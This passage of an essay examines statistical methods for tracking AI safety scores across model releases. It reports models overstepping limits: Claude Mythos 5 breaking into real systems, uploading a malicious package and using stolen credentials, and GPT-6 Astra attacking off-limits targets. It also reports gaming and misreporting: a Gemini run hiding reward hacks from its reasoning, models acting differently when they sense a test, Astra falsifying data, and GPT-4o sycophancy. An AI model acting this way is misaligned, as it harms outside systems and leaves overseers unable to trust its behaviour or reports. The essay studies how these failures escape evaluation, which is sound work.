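Readers of the earlier system cards had even less chance to notice. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 Instant scored 2.2 points lower than its predecessor in this category, but describes the new models as generally on par with the old ones or better. The score fell most with the next model, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) has no row for the category.

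An update to GPT-5.5 Instant later in May reversed the loss, scoring 0.991 on the August tests, against 0.829 for the original version. The score then fell again, to 0.939 for the June update and 0.922 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI compared Sol with the June update and found no significant difference in this category, but Sol scored 0.069 lower than the May update from three months earlier.

Model B can be comparable to model A, and C to B, while C is clearly worse than A. Each time the developer approves a slightly worse model, that model becomes the baseline, so the next comparison leaves out the earlier loss. Statisticians who design drug trials use the term biocreep for the same problem, in which each new drug may be a little worse than the one before it and then becomes the standard for the next.

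Suppose a dimension has 400 prompts, consecutive models disagree on 10% of them, and each release scores 1.5 points lower than the last. A two-sided test at the 5% level raises an alert when the score falls by about 3.1 points or more, so each comparison with the previous model has about a 16% chance of raising one. After six releases, the model has lost 9 points. If it now disagrees with the original model on 20% of the prompts, comparing those two models directly has about a 98% chance of detecting the loss.

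### Fixed baselines and cumulative-sum charts

The simplest remedy is to compare every new model with a fixed baseline as well as with its predecessor. OpenAI already reruns older models on its current tests, so it would only need to mark statistically significant changes from the oldest one too. It can't just compare the figures published in old system cards, because they vary even for nominally the same model. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 0.781 on graphic violence in March, 0.867 on the renamed gore category in May and 0.812 in August.

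A fixed baseline can hide declines if it is weak. OpenAI compared GPT-5.1 Instant with two versions of GPT-5 Instant. GPT-5.1 Instant beat the August 2025 version on all 13 content tests, but that version had scored just 0.251 on mental health. Against the October version, GPT-5.1 Instant did worse on mental health (0.883 against 0.944), emotional reliance, violent content and sexual content. OpenAI would have missed these declines if it had kept the August version as its only baseline.

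Using the best score so far as the baseline avoids that problem, but the highest of several noisy scores is usually partly luck, so later models will tend to fall short of it even if they are just as safe. The developer can reduce this bias by rerunning the evaluation on the best model several times and using the average score.

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of small shortfalls. Factories have used it since the 1950s to notice when a machine slowly drifts out of adjustment. Let dₜ be how far the score of release t is below a fixed target, in standard errors. The running total is

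Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + dₜ − k)

where C₀ = 0 and k is an allowance that stops ordinary noise from accumulating. The chart raises an alert when the total passes a limit h. Common choices are k = 0.5 and h = 5. If six releases fall short of the target by 1.2, 0.9, 1.6, 1.4, 1.8 and 1.3 standard errors, the total goes 0.7, 1.1, 2.2, 3.1, 4.4, 5.2, and the sixth release triggers the alert. No single score was even two standard errors below the target.

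With these settings, the chart takes about 10 scores on average to detect a lasting fall of one standard error. A rule that alerts only when a single score falls three standard errors below the target takes about 44. Both give fewer than one false alarm in 700 scores when nothing has changed.

Collecting ten scores still takes a long time if the developer adds only one per release. OpenAI went through seven versions of ChatGPT's everyday model in the nine months to August 2026, so at that rate the chart would need more than a year. The chart works better with frequent measurements, such as weekly samples of real conversations or tests on the intermediate versions of a model during training. The developer also needs to know the target precisely. If the baseline model got a lucky score, every later model will seem to fall short, and the chart will add up the same error each time.

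A developer can run a CUSUM on an overall score to catch declines that are small on every dimension and in every release. But the overall score can recover while one dimension doesn't. On the August tests, the average of the eight content categories rose from 0.900 for GPT-5.3 Instant to 0.922 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the gore score was still lower, at 0.765 compared with 0.812.

### Putting the trade-offs into numbers

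Most new models do better on some dimensions and worse on others, so releasing one implies a judgement that the gains outweigh the losses. With separate scores, the developer can leave that judgement unstated. An overall score requires a weight for each dimension, which others can dispute and the developer can't quietly change to suit the latest model.

An overall score loses this advantage when its weights aren't published. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.3 Instant performed on average above GPT-5.1 Instant and below GPT-5.2 Instant on its disallowed-content tests, but didn't explain how it calculated the average. A plain average of the eight content scores puts GPT-5.3 slightly below GPT-5.1, at 0.905 against 0.909. Adding the three mental-health scores puts it above, at 0.921 against 0.899. Both averages depend heavily on one category, nonviolent illicit behaviour, where the score rose from 0.656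 to 0.921, while five of the other seven content scores fell.

Weighting dimensions by severity also changes what the pooled test can detect. In the 20-dimension example, one dimension, say help with biological weapons, might count ten times as much as each of the others. If that dimension alone falls by four standard errors, the weighted test detects it 98% of the time, compared with 89% for separate tests. If one of the other nineteen falls by the same amount, the weighted test detects it only 10% of the time. The power to detect a fall of one standard error on every dimension drops from 99.8% to 84%. This loss of sensitivity is reasonable if the weights are right, but the developer has to choose them before seeing the results.

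Companies with long experience of A/B testing call a single combined measure an "overall evaluation criterion". *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes why the music service Spotify doesn't rely on one. Developing a good criterion generally takes long research and strong agreement within the company, a diverse business may need more than one, and staff can find a complicated formula hard to interpret. Such criteria also tend to leave out the measures that must not get worse.

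Spotify instead writes down a decision rule before each experiment. For example, a change might have to increase the minutes people spend on music without reducing podcast minutes by more than a set amount, called the non-inferiority margin. Spotify also tests every measure for deterioration. The margin makes the trade-off explicit without weights because it sets how much podcast listening Spotify would risk for a gain in music. But like any comparison with the previous version, a margin can let small losses add up. If a safety rule allows a loss of one point per release, ten releases can lose ten points without breaking it, unless the developer also sets a limit against a fixed baseline.

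## The case that separate scores give false assurance

Separate alerts and pooled tests both depend on which tests a developer has chosen to run. If a model has a hidden failure, meaning one that none of the tests measures, every score can look acceptable, and so can any average of the scores. A long table of good scores may make things worse, since a reader who sees thirty kinds of behaviour in it can easily assume that it covers everything important.

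### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an updated GPT-4o to ChatGPT users. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that it not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

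The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce highly rated responses, and users sometimes prefer responses that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

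Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual checks. The offline tests, which cover mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, mostly looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mainly with malicious users, but a sycophantic model can harm people with no bad intentions. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

OpenAI also has experienced staff try out each model by hand. Some said this one felt slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy itself. No test in the release process tracked sycophancy, even though OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of that process.

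OpenAI launched the update when its numbers were good but a few people were uneasy about it. By Sunday 27 April it could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

A sycophancy score with its own alert would probably have caught this, so the episode counts more against OpenAI's choice of dimensions than against scoring dimensions separately. But the A/B test was also weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI judges A/B tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained the model to earn better ratings, so approval should have risen whether or not the answers had improved.

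### Gaps in a much broader audit

Anthropic's behavioural audit does score sycophancy, but Anthropic still lists seven potential blind spots in it:

| Blind spot | Why the audit may miss a problem |
|---|---|
| Realism of the scenarios | Invented situations may not unfold as real ones would |
| Realism of the sandbox (the isolated computer used for the test) | Flaws in it can tip the model off that it is in a test |
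| Very long sessions | It can take many turns to talk a model into misbehaving |
| Several models working together | The investigator plays all the other models, which may not reproduce how real groups behave |
| Language | Most sessions are in English |
| Effects of a jailbreak | The audit mostly checks whether a jailbreak yields harmful help, and not for subtler changes in behaviour afterwards |
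| Impossible tasks | Models sometimes look for holes in the sandbox when a task has no permitted solution, and the audit has limited coverage of such tasks |

Impossible tasks had already caused trouble. In 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during hacking exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

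These were exercises that Anthropic regularly runs before releasing a model. Its pre-release audits had nevertheless given no warning of misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never tested how a model behaves in an exercise that both gives mixed signals about whether it is real and has no solution within the rules. In June, Anthropic rated the alignment risk from Mythos 5 as "very low". The September card for Mythos 5.1 gives that model a higher risk rating, "low", and cites the incidents as the reason, although the newer model behaves better than Mythos 5 on the audit.

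The list of blind spots also omits the thin coverage of certain rare but serious behaviours, as Mythos 5 noted when it reviewed the draft of Anthropic's findings. Anthropic replied that some behaviours are too rare for any feasible number of sessions to measure well, and that this is an inherent limit of behavioural testing.

If a model does something dangerous in one session out of 10,000, an audit of 4,100 sessions has a 66% chance of missing it. Even if the audit finds no cases, the true rate could be as high as one in 1,400 at 95% confidence, or about 700 cases a day at a million sessions a day. These figures assume that the audit is a random sample of real use. Anthropic instead picks scenarios that are likely to provoke bad behaviour, which greatly improves the odds of catching the kinds of misbehaviour it has thought of but may do nothing for the others.

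### When misbehaviour becomes harder to see

A score can also improve for the wrong reason. A test counts only the misbehaviour that its grader notices. If h is the share of sessions in which the model misbehaves and v is the share of those that the grader notices, the measured rate is

m = h × v

The measured rate falls if the model behaves better, and it also falls if its misbehaviour becomes harder to notice.

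Google saw this happen in a training run described in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this "chain of thought" for signs of trouble. In that run, Google mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut, or reward hack, is a way to score well without doing the task, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

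Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), shows that terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent over the run. Meanwhile, solution features that usually indicate a shortcut became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, so that for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. About 89 of the first group and 80 of the second would have appeared in the model's reasoning. A developer who counted only those shortcuts would have recorded a 10% improvement, and one who counted the terms a 61% improvement, even though the model was cheating more.

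Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty was applied without access to the reasoning. The model in that run kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The affected run was small and didn't produce a released model, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a full-scale model. Google cites the result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

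A model's reasoning can become misleading without such a mistake. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments in which openly available models learned to cheat during training. When the training included a common penalty for drifting too far from the original model, the models cheated while their reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem.

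### The incentive to improve a tracked score

Training strengthens whatever raises the reward. In Google's run, leaving shortcuts out of the reasoning raised it, so the model stopped mentioning them, although nobody at Google wanted that. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target.

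A developer can inflate a score without using the test in training. Suppose a company trains ten equally safe models, tests them all and releases the one with the best score. If the typical noise in a score is 2 points, the released model will on average score about 3 points above its true level. The published table will then show an improvement over an equally safe baseline that wasn't selected for its score.

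Alerts add to the pressure to train for the test. When an alert goes off, engineers can look for the cause of the behaviour, or they can train the model on prompts that resemble the test until the alert clears. Training to clear the alert is often quicker, and more tempting if the alert is holding up a release, but it may not change how the model responds to other kinds of prompts. An overall score has a similar weakness, because a developer can raise it by improving whichever dimension is easiest.

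The usual protection is to keep the tests separate from training. Anthropic states that its alignment tests don't share tooling, prompts or detailed scenario designs with its training, except where it marks otherwise. OpenAI built two of its alignment tests for GPT-6 Astra after the model had finished training. It also generated half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak set with an attacker model it had not used to produce training data.

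These precautions make a good score more informative about new situations, but they become less effective with use. Each time a developer adjusts the next model in response to results from a separate test, the test influences training a little. Keeping the test separate from training also doesn't help if the grader misses the same misbehaviour in both.

### Scores that other scores depend on

Some dimensions determine how far we can trust the scores on the others. One is monitorability, which is how well a monitoring system can tell from a model's reasoning and actions that it is misbehaving. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that the model is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but less monitorable.

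The alignment results improved a great deal. In this table, lower is better:

| What OpenAI measured | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a safety check that had refused a command | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or an access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked an off-limits decoy during a very hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused harm or acted without permission in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
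| Received a flag for serious misbehaviour in replayed coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

Over the same upgrade, Astra's reasoning became less likely to reveal misbehaviour, and Astra became better at controlling what it writes there. Some of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection. Those tests measure whether Astra can avoid detection and don't establish that it would do so unprompted.

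The last row of the table depends directly on monitorability because OpenAI's monitor judged the model's chain of thought. The monitor flagged 73 of 54,218 tasks for Sol and 34 for Astra. If the two models had behaved equally badly, the share of serious cases the monitor noticed would have had to fall by more than half, for example from 90% for Sol to 42% for Astra, which seems unlikely. OpenAI's tests also indicate that highly destructive actions are usually recognisable without the reasoning, so most of the improvement is probably real.

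The drop in milder flags, from 19.5% of tasks to 13.6%, is less convincing, because a fall in the monitor's detection rate from 90% to 63% would be enough to explain it. These flags include deception and concealed uncertainty, which are hard to tell from honest mistakes without candid reasoning to read.

The first three rows depend less on the reasoning, because the failures there are actions. Their other weakness is that a model may recognise that it is probably in a test and behave differently, which is called evaluation awareness. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and misbehaves in 5% of the sessions it takes to be real. If it recognises 40% of the tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 3%. Its successor misbehaves in 6% of the sessions it takes to be real but recognises 80% of the tests, so its measured rate is 1.2%. The measured rate has fallen by more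 than half, even though the successor misbehaves more often with ordinary users.

Astra mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of the replayed coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, found that Astra did so in 41.1% of its own scenarios, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo still concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because Astra so often recognised the tests and Apollo had only three days to run them.

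OpenAI checked whether awareness of being tested explained the fall in serious flags. It left out the tasks in which either model had mentioned being in a test, and Astra still had about 57% fewer flags. This is useful evidence, but it covers only awareness that a model puts into words. Anthropic has found signs of unstated evaluation awareness by examining Mythos 5.1's internal workings, and a check like OpenAI's can rule out less as a model reveals less in its reasoning.

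A model can also be wrong about being in a test. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while attacking real systems. So a developer can't dismiss a bad score just because the model wrote that the situation looked fake.

OpenAI noticed the fall in monitorability and reported it prominently, which supports scoring it separately. An average would probably have hidden it behind the alignment gains. But a rule that treats every dimension alike will raise one alert for monitorability and leave the other scores unchanged, even though some of them have become less certain. OpenAI cited Astra's better alignment results as its reason for releasing the model despite the decline. That argument is partly circular, since some of those results come from monitoring the model. A better rule would require the developer to use another method to recheck every score that relies on the model's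 reasoning.

### Ways to narrow the gaps

None of these cases favours an overall score. An average of OpenAI's tests in April 2025 would also have contained no information about sycophancy, and a pooled test detects small declines only in behaviour that somebody has measured. People who reject separate scores because they miss unmeasured behaviour should reject an average of those scores for the same reason. How much confidence either kind of score deserves is a separate question.

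A catch-all dimension, such as the "misaligned behavior" score in Anthropic's audit, can register misbehaviour that nobody thought to give its own category. But the misbehaviour still has to occur in one of the scenarios, and the judge model has to identify it as bad. A judge model might well have rated the April 2025 model's warm, agreeable answers as helpful.

Open-ended audits go further by searching for new scenarios. In one approach Anthropic describes, researchers think of situations where a failure could do harm, simulate them with an auditing tool, and read the transcripts themselves. If they see something odd, they can vary the scenario to investigate it. This finds problems that a fixed set of prompts would miss, but someone still has to think of the situation, and the estimates of how often the behaviour occurs are rough. The search also changes as the researchers learn, which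 makes models hard to compare. This approach is therefore better for finding new dimensions to score than for raising alerts on them.

Outside testers bring different ideas for tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. OpenAI's own decoy test, on a closely related behaviour, had found no attacks. But AISI's result has the same difficulty as the others, because Astra often considered that the exercise might be simulated, and AISI doesn't yet know how much that affected its behaviour.

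Expert judgement came closest to catching the GPT-4o problem before release, and OpenAI has since said that such concerns can block a launch. But it is hard to know how much weight to give a tester's feeling that a model is slightly off. We know about this case because the testers turned out to be right. OpenAI hasn't published how often its testers had similar doubts about models that caused no trouble, so we don't know how often their judgement raises false alarms. We also don't know how often it catches real problems.

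Developers can also add a new dimension after each unexpected problem. OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process, and Anthropic built tests that recreate parts of its hacking incidents. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. Anthropic can now track that behaviour from one model to the next, but it expects other gaps remain.

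## How many false alarms separate dimensions produce

Each extra dimension gives an alert system another chance to go off by mistake. Suppose every test has a probability a of raising a false alarm and the k tests are independent. The chance that all of them stay quiet when nothing has worsened is (1 − a)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − a)ᵏ

At a one-sided 5% level, the numbers grow quickly:

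| Dimensions | Chance of at least one false alarm | Average number of false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 8 | 34% | 0.4 |
| 20 | 64% | 1 |
| 60 | 95% | 3 |

If the dimensions overlap, false alarms tend to occur together. That makes a release with no false alarms more likely than the table implies, but the average number per release stays the same.

OpenAI's asterisks are somewhat less prone to false alarms. Its McNemar test appears to be two-sided, so at the 5% level an unchanged model has at most a 2.5% chance of a false asterisk for a decline on any one score. Across the 15 content, image and conversation scores for GPT-5.5 Instant, the chance of at least one such asterisk is at most about 32% if the scores are independent. The true figure is probably lower, because an exact test on a small set of prompts has few possible results that count as significant.

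### Correcting for the number of tests

Statisticians have several ways to tighten the individual tests. The table applies three of them to the same eight p-values, sorted from smallest to largest, with an overall level of 5%. Each cell gives the limit the p-value has to meet.

| p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0063, alert | 0.0063, alert | 0.0063, alert |
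| 0.007 | 0.0063 | 0.0071, alert | 0.0125, alert |
| 0.015 | 0.0063 | 0.0083 | 0.0188, alert |
| 0.024 | 0.0063 | stopped | 0.0250, alert |
| 0.045 | 0.0063 | stopped | 0.0313 |
| 0.210 | 0.0063 | stopped | 0.0375 |
| 0.480 | 0.0063 | stopped | 0.0438 |
| 0.830 | 0.0063 | stopped | 0.0500 |

Without a correction, five of the eight p-values would trigger an alert. Bonferroni divides the 5% threshold by eight, which leaves one alert. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/8, the next with 0.05/7 and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its limit, which gives two alerts. Benjamini-Hochberg compares the i-th smallest p-value with i × 0.05/8, finds the largest one within its limit, and raises an alert for that one and every smaller one, which gives four alerts.

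Bonferroni and Holm both control the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of even one false alarm, however the dimensions are related. Holm never raises fewer alerts than Bonferroni. Benjamini-Hochberg controls the false discovery rate, which is the average share of alerts that are false. Its guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively related in certain ways.

All three corrections make real declines harder to detect. Suppose one dimension's true score falls by three standard errors. An uncorrected test detects this 91% of the time. With Bonferroni, the detection rate is 69% for 8 dimensions, 58% for 20 and 44% for 60. Restoring 91% with 20 dimensions would take about 1.9 times as many prompts. Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg do little better than Bonferroni when only one dimension has fallen, but the advantage grows when many have. If ten of the 20 dimensions fall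 by three standard errors, Bonferroni detects each decline 58% of the time, Holm about 62% and Benjamini-Hochberg roughly 80%.

Which error rate to control depends on what happens after an alert. If an engineer only has to read some responses, a developer can tolerate a few false alarms among many real ones, so the false discovery rate is the natural one to control. If any alert holds up the release, a single false one is enough to delay it needlessly, so the family-wise error rate matters more. Schultzberg and colleagues prefer Bonferroni to Holm at Spotify because it gives simple confidence intervals that staff who aren't statisticians can interpret.

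Some developers openly skip the correction for multiple comparisons. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol wrote new final responses to past conversations with GPT-5.5. The company compared how often each model produced disallowed content, testing each category at a two-sided 10% level without the correction. Two changes were significant, a rise in disallowed sexual content from 0.05% to 0.07% and a fall in disallowed mental-health responses from 0.03% to 0.02%. Even if no rate had changed, this test could flag up to one category in ten on average, so both results could easily be noise. A lenient level makes sense for a first warning, since missing a real problem may be worse than investigating a false alarm, but it makes each warning weaker evidence of a real change.

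When effects are large, most remain significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. *Mind the GAP* (2026) compares the safety of six models that can use software tools, under three kinds of instructions, which makes 18 planned comparisons. The Bonferroni correction lowered the significance threshold for each to about 0.0028, and 16 of the 18 were still significant, with differences of 21 to 57 points. The paper reports that, with about 252 runs per condition, the smallest change it could detect with 80% power was 10 to 13 points. That range matches an uncorrected 5% test. At the corrected threshold, it would be about 14 to 17 points, and most of the declines in OpenAI's tables are much smaller than that.

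### Two release rules with opposite corrections

Schultzberg and colleagues show that the right correction depends on how the developer combines the test results. The rule often taught, to apply corrections like these whenever there are many tests, is therefore wrong for some decisions.

A rule that blocks a release if any dimension is significantly worse needs a correction for false alarms. A single false alarm is enough to block a good model, and each dimension adds another chance of one.

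A rule that releases a model only if the developer can show that every dimension is within its non-inferiority margin needs no correction for the number of dimensions. Each dimension's test starts from the assumption that the model is worse than the margin allows, and the developer has to produce enough evidence to reject that. If a model does handle self-harm worse than the margin allows, it has at most a 5% chance of passing the self-harm test at the 5% level, and it can't be released without passing. Adding 19 other tests can't raise its chance of release, because it has to pass those as well.

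The extra tests do make it harder for a good model to pass. If ten independent tests each have 80% power to approve an unchanged model, the model passes all ten with a probability of

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%

To get back to about 80%, the developer can divide the 20% chance of failure by ten and give each test 98% power, since 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82%. The number of prompts needed is proportional to the square of the sum of two cut-offs from the normal distribution, one for the significance level and one for the power. For a one-sided 5% level, the increase is

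((1.645 + 2.054) / (1.645 + 0.842))² ≈ 2.2

so each dimension needs about 2.2 times as many prompts.

Spotify's actual rule combines both kinds of test. It approves a change only if at least one measure the change was meant to improve has improved, every protected measure is within its margin, no measure is significantly worse, and the experiment ran properly. Schultzberg and colleagues simulated this rule for a change that really was good, with five measures to improve and five to protect, all independent. They wanted the rule to approve the change at least 80% of the time, but with no correction it did so only 26% of the time. Applying Bonferroni to the improvement and deterioration tests raised this to 32%. Also giving the tests enough data to account for the number of protected measures raised it to 86%.

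### Why "not significantly worse" does not mean "no worse"

A score without an asterisk for statistical significance may still have fallen a lot. If GPT-5.5 Instant's fall on extremism came from three failures on 53 prompts, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the true fall is about 14 points. OpenAI nevertheless counted the two models as comparable on extremism. It similarly described most regressions as not statistically significant in its card for the larger GPT-5.5, and used the same phrase for a fall on hateful image input in the GPT-6 Astra card.

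Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) compare two release rules in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*. Suppose a model is truly 20 points worse on some dimension, the developer tolerates a loss of 5 points, and the standard error is 10 points. A rule that releases the model unless the measured loss is significantly greater than 5 points would release it 56% of the time. A rule that requires significant evidence that the loss is less than 5 points would release it 0.08% of the time. Noisier tests make the first rule easier to pass and the second harder, so under the first rule a developer who tests less carefully releases more models.

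They also simulated both rules with several dimensions, which they call slices, and 512 examples per slice. The harmful model was 2.2 points worse on one slice, just past a 2-point margin, and 8 points better on all the others. The safe model was 1 point better on every slice.

| Slices | Harmful model released if no loss significantly exceeds the margin | Harmful model released if every slice must be shown to be within the margin | Safe model released under the stricter rule |
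|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.7% | 2.9% | 96.0% |
| 8 | 98.9% | 2.6% | 69.4% |
| 32 | 99.7% | 2.6% | 23.9% |

The first column rises because Zhang and colleagues applied a Bonferroni correction to that rule. The correction prevents false alarms but also makes real declines harder to detect, so each dimension a developer adds makes a bad model more likely to pass.

The 99.7% is less alarming than it looks, because the harmful model was only 0.2 points past the margin, and few people would treat 2.2 points as a disaster if 2.0 was acceptable. The last column shows a bigger practical problem. About three times in four, the strict rule rejected a model that had improved on all 32 slices. With 2,048 examples per slice, it approved that model almost every time.

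The stricter rule does need a correction for repeated attempts. If a developer adjusts a failed model and retests it on the same prompts, each attempt is another chance to pass by luck. In another simulation, Zhang and colleagues ran 100 candidate models through the gate, all slightly past the margin. At least one passed an uncorrected 5% test in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% by the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%. They recommend choosing one candidate on separate data, testing it once, and keeping the old model if it fails.

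### Choosing a margin

The margin should reflect how much harm a loss would do. If a failure on weapons does ten times as much harm as a failure on gore, and users make both kinds of request equally often, the weapons margin should be a tenth as wide.

A narrow margin is expensive to test, because the number of prompts grows with the inverse square of the margin. Suppose the new model is just as safe as the old one and the two get different results on 10% of prompts. At a one-sided 5% level, showing that the loss is within the margin takes roughly this many prompts:

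| Margin | Prompts for 80% power | Prompts for 98% power |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 250 | 550 |
| 3 points | 690 | 1,500 |
| 2 points | 1,550 | 3,400 |
| 1 point | 6,200 | 13,700 |

Narrowing a margin tenfold requires a hundred times as many prompts. The most serious dimensions therefore need the largest test sets, although dangerous requests are often the hardest to write and grade.

Models that almost never fail are easier to test. If the new model passes all of 300 prompts, the developer can be 95% confident that its failure rate on prompts of that kind is below 1%. If so, it can't be more than one percentage point worse than any earlier model. For very serious harms, an absolute limit on the failure rate may be more practical than a margin relative to a baseline, and it doesn't loosen if the baseline gets worse.

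A margin also has to suit the test prompts. If a developer tests on hard prompts, as OpenAI does, and wants to limit harm to real users, it has to estimate what a one-point loss on the test would mean in ordinary use, and that estimate may be rough.

The developer should set the margin before seeing the results. Zhang and colleagues advise basing it on what the application needs, not on how uncertain the candidate's scores are, since a developer could otherwise widen the margin until the model passes.

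A test with a wide margin can miss a real loss. If a score falls by 1.5 points with a standard error of 0.4, the model passes a test with a 3-point margin even though it is significantly worse than before. Schultzberg and colleagues therefore test every protected measure both against the margin and for a significant decline.

Some automated training systems already use different margins for different tests. In *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), a small model trains on tasks it proposes itself, and a gate checks each new version. The gate allows accuracy to drop by up to 5 points on the test set of any earlier release, but by only 2 points on a fixed set of general tasks. It compares measured accuracy with these limits instead of requiring evidence that the true drop is within them. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, a gate of this type released the harmful model about 41% of the time.

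### Gates that allow no decline

The simplest gate blocks a release if any score falls at all, so it mostly responds to noise. Ignoring exact ties, an unchanged model has about a 50% chance of scoring lower than before on any one dimension. With eight independent dimensions, the chance that none falls is about 1 in 256.

Running the same model twice can change its scores. When Kübler and colleagues repeated an evaluation of Llama 3.1 8B with the same command, 1.3% of the answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. Using different software or hardware, which in theory shouldn't matter, raised this to as much as 2.8%. On one benchmark, the score moved by 0.53 points. These differences come from rounding errors in the arithmetic, and none was statistically significant. Kübler and colleagues also cite earlier work that found deviations of up to 9% in models that reason at length before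 answering.

Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues (2026), in *Enmo Safety*, describe a gate that went wrong in an even simpler way. Their system, built at Intel, surrounds an existing chat model with safety instructions and filters. A second model proposes one change at a time, and the gate keeps a change only if the rate of unsafe responses on a test set doesn't rise. The gate rejected one proposal because the rate had gone from 1 of 90 responses (1.11%) to 1 of 89 (1.12%), but it had risen only because a platform error left out one test item. Khan and colleagues changed the gate to compare only items scored under both versions, and the proposal then passed.

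That was a bookkeeping error, and fixing it didn't make the gate less sensitive to noise. The gate later rejected a redesign that cut Claude Haiku 4.5's total failures, including refusals of harmless requests, from 23 to 21, because unsafe responses had risen from 2 to 3. If only one item changed, the one-sided p-value is 0.5, the same as the chance of heads in a coin toss. The redesign may still have been worse, but one more unsafe response is too little evidence to tell.

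The same gate also stopped proposals that did look dangerous. One redesign raised GPT-5.3-Codex's unsafe responses from 2 to 8. If six items got worse independently and none got better, the one-sided p-value is about 0.016, so a test at the 5% level would also have caught it.

Zero tolerance makes more sense for behaviour that is unacceptable even once. If a model gives working instructions for a biological weapon, that response is reason enough to stop, whether or not the previous model did the same. The developer doesn't need to compare scores.

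### Checking every day

Monitoring after release multiplies the number of tests again, because the developer repeats them. Suppose the developer checks 20 dimensions every day and sets each test's false-alarm rate to 0.1%. That gives an average of 20 × 0.001 = 0.02 false alarms a day, or one every 50 days. At 5% per test, the average would be one a day, which could soon wear out the staff who have to check the alarms.

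Reducing this to one false alarm a year requires a level of about 0.014% per test, which slows detection. If a dimension suddenly falls by three standard errors and stays there, the test at 0.1% raises an alert on 46% of days, so detection takes about two days on average. At 0.014%, the test raises an alert on about 26% of days, so detection takes about four days. That delay may be acceptable for a small decline but not for a dangerous one, so a developer could use different levels for different dimensions.

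These figures assume that the developer uses a fresh sample each day. Developers also often keep adding data to one test and check the p-value after each batch. If a developer checks ten times at equally spaced points and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, the chance of a false alarm is about 19%, not 5%. With enough checks, a false alarm becomes almost certain.

Sequential tests allow continuous checking. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) uses an approach called testing by betting. In a simplified version, the tester starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and looks only at prompts on which exactly one of the two models fails. On each of these prompts, the tester bets half of the current money that the new model is the one that failed. The money grows by 50% if the bet wins and shrinks by 50% if it loses.

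If the two models are equally safe, this is a fair game. By Ville's inequality, the chance that a fair game ever multiplies the stake by 20 is at most 1 in 20. So an alert that goes off when the money reaches 20 times the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever giving a false alarm, however often the developer looks.

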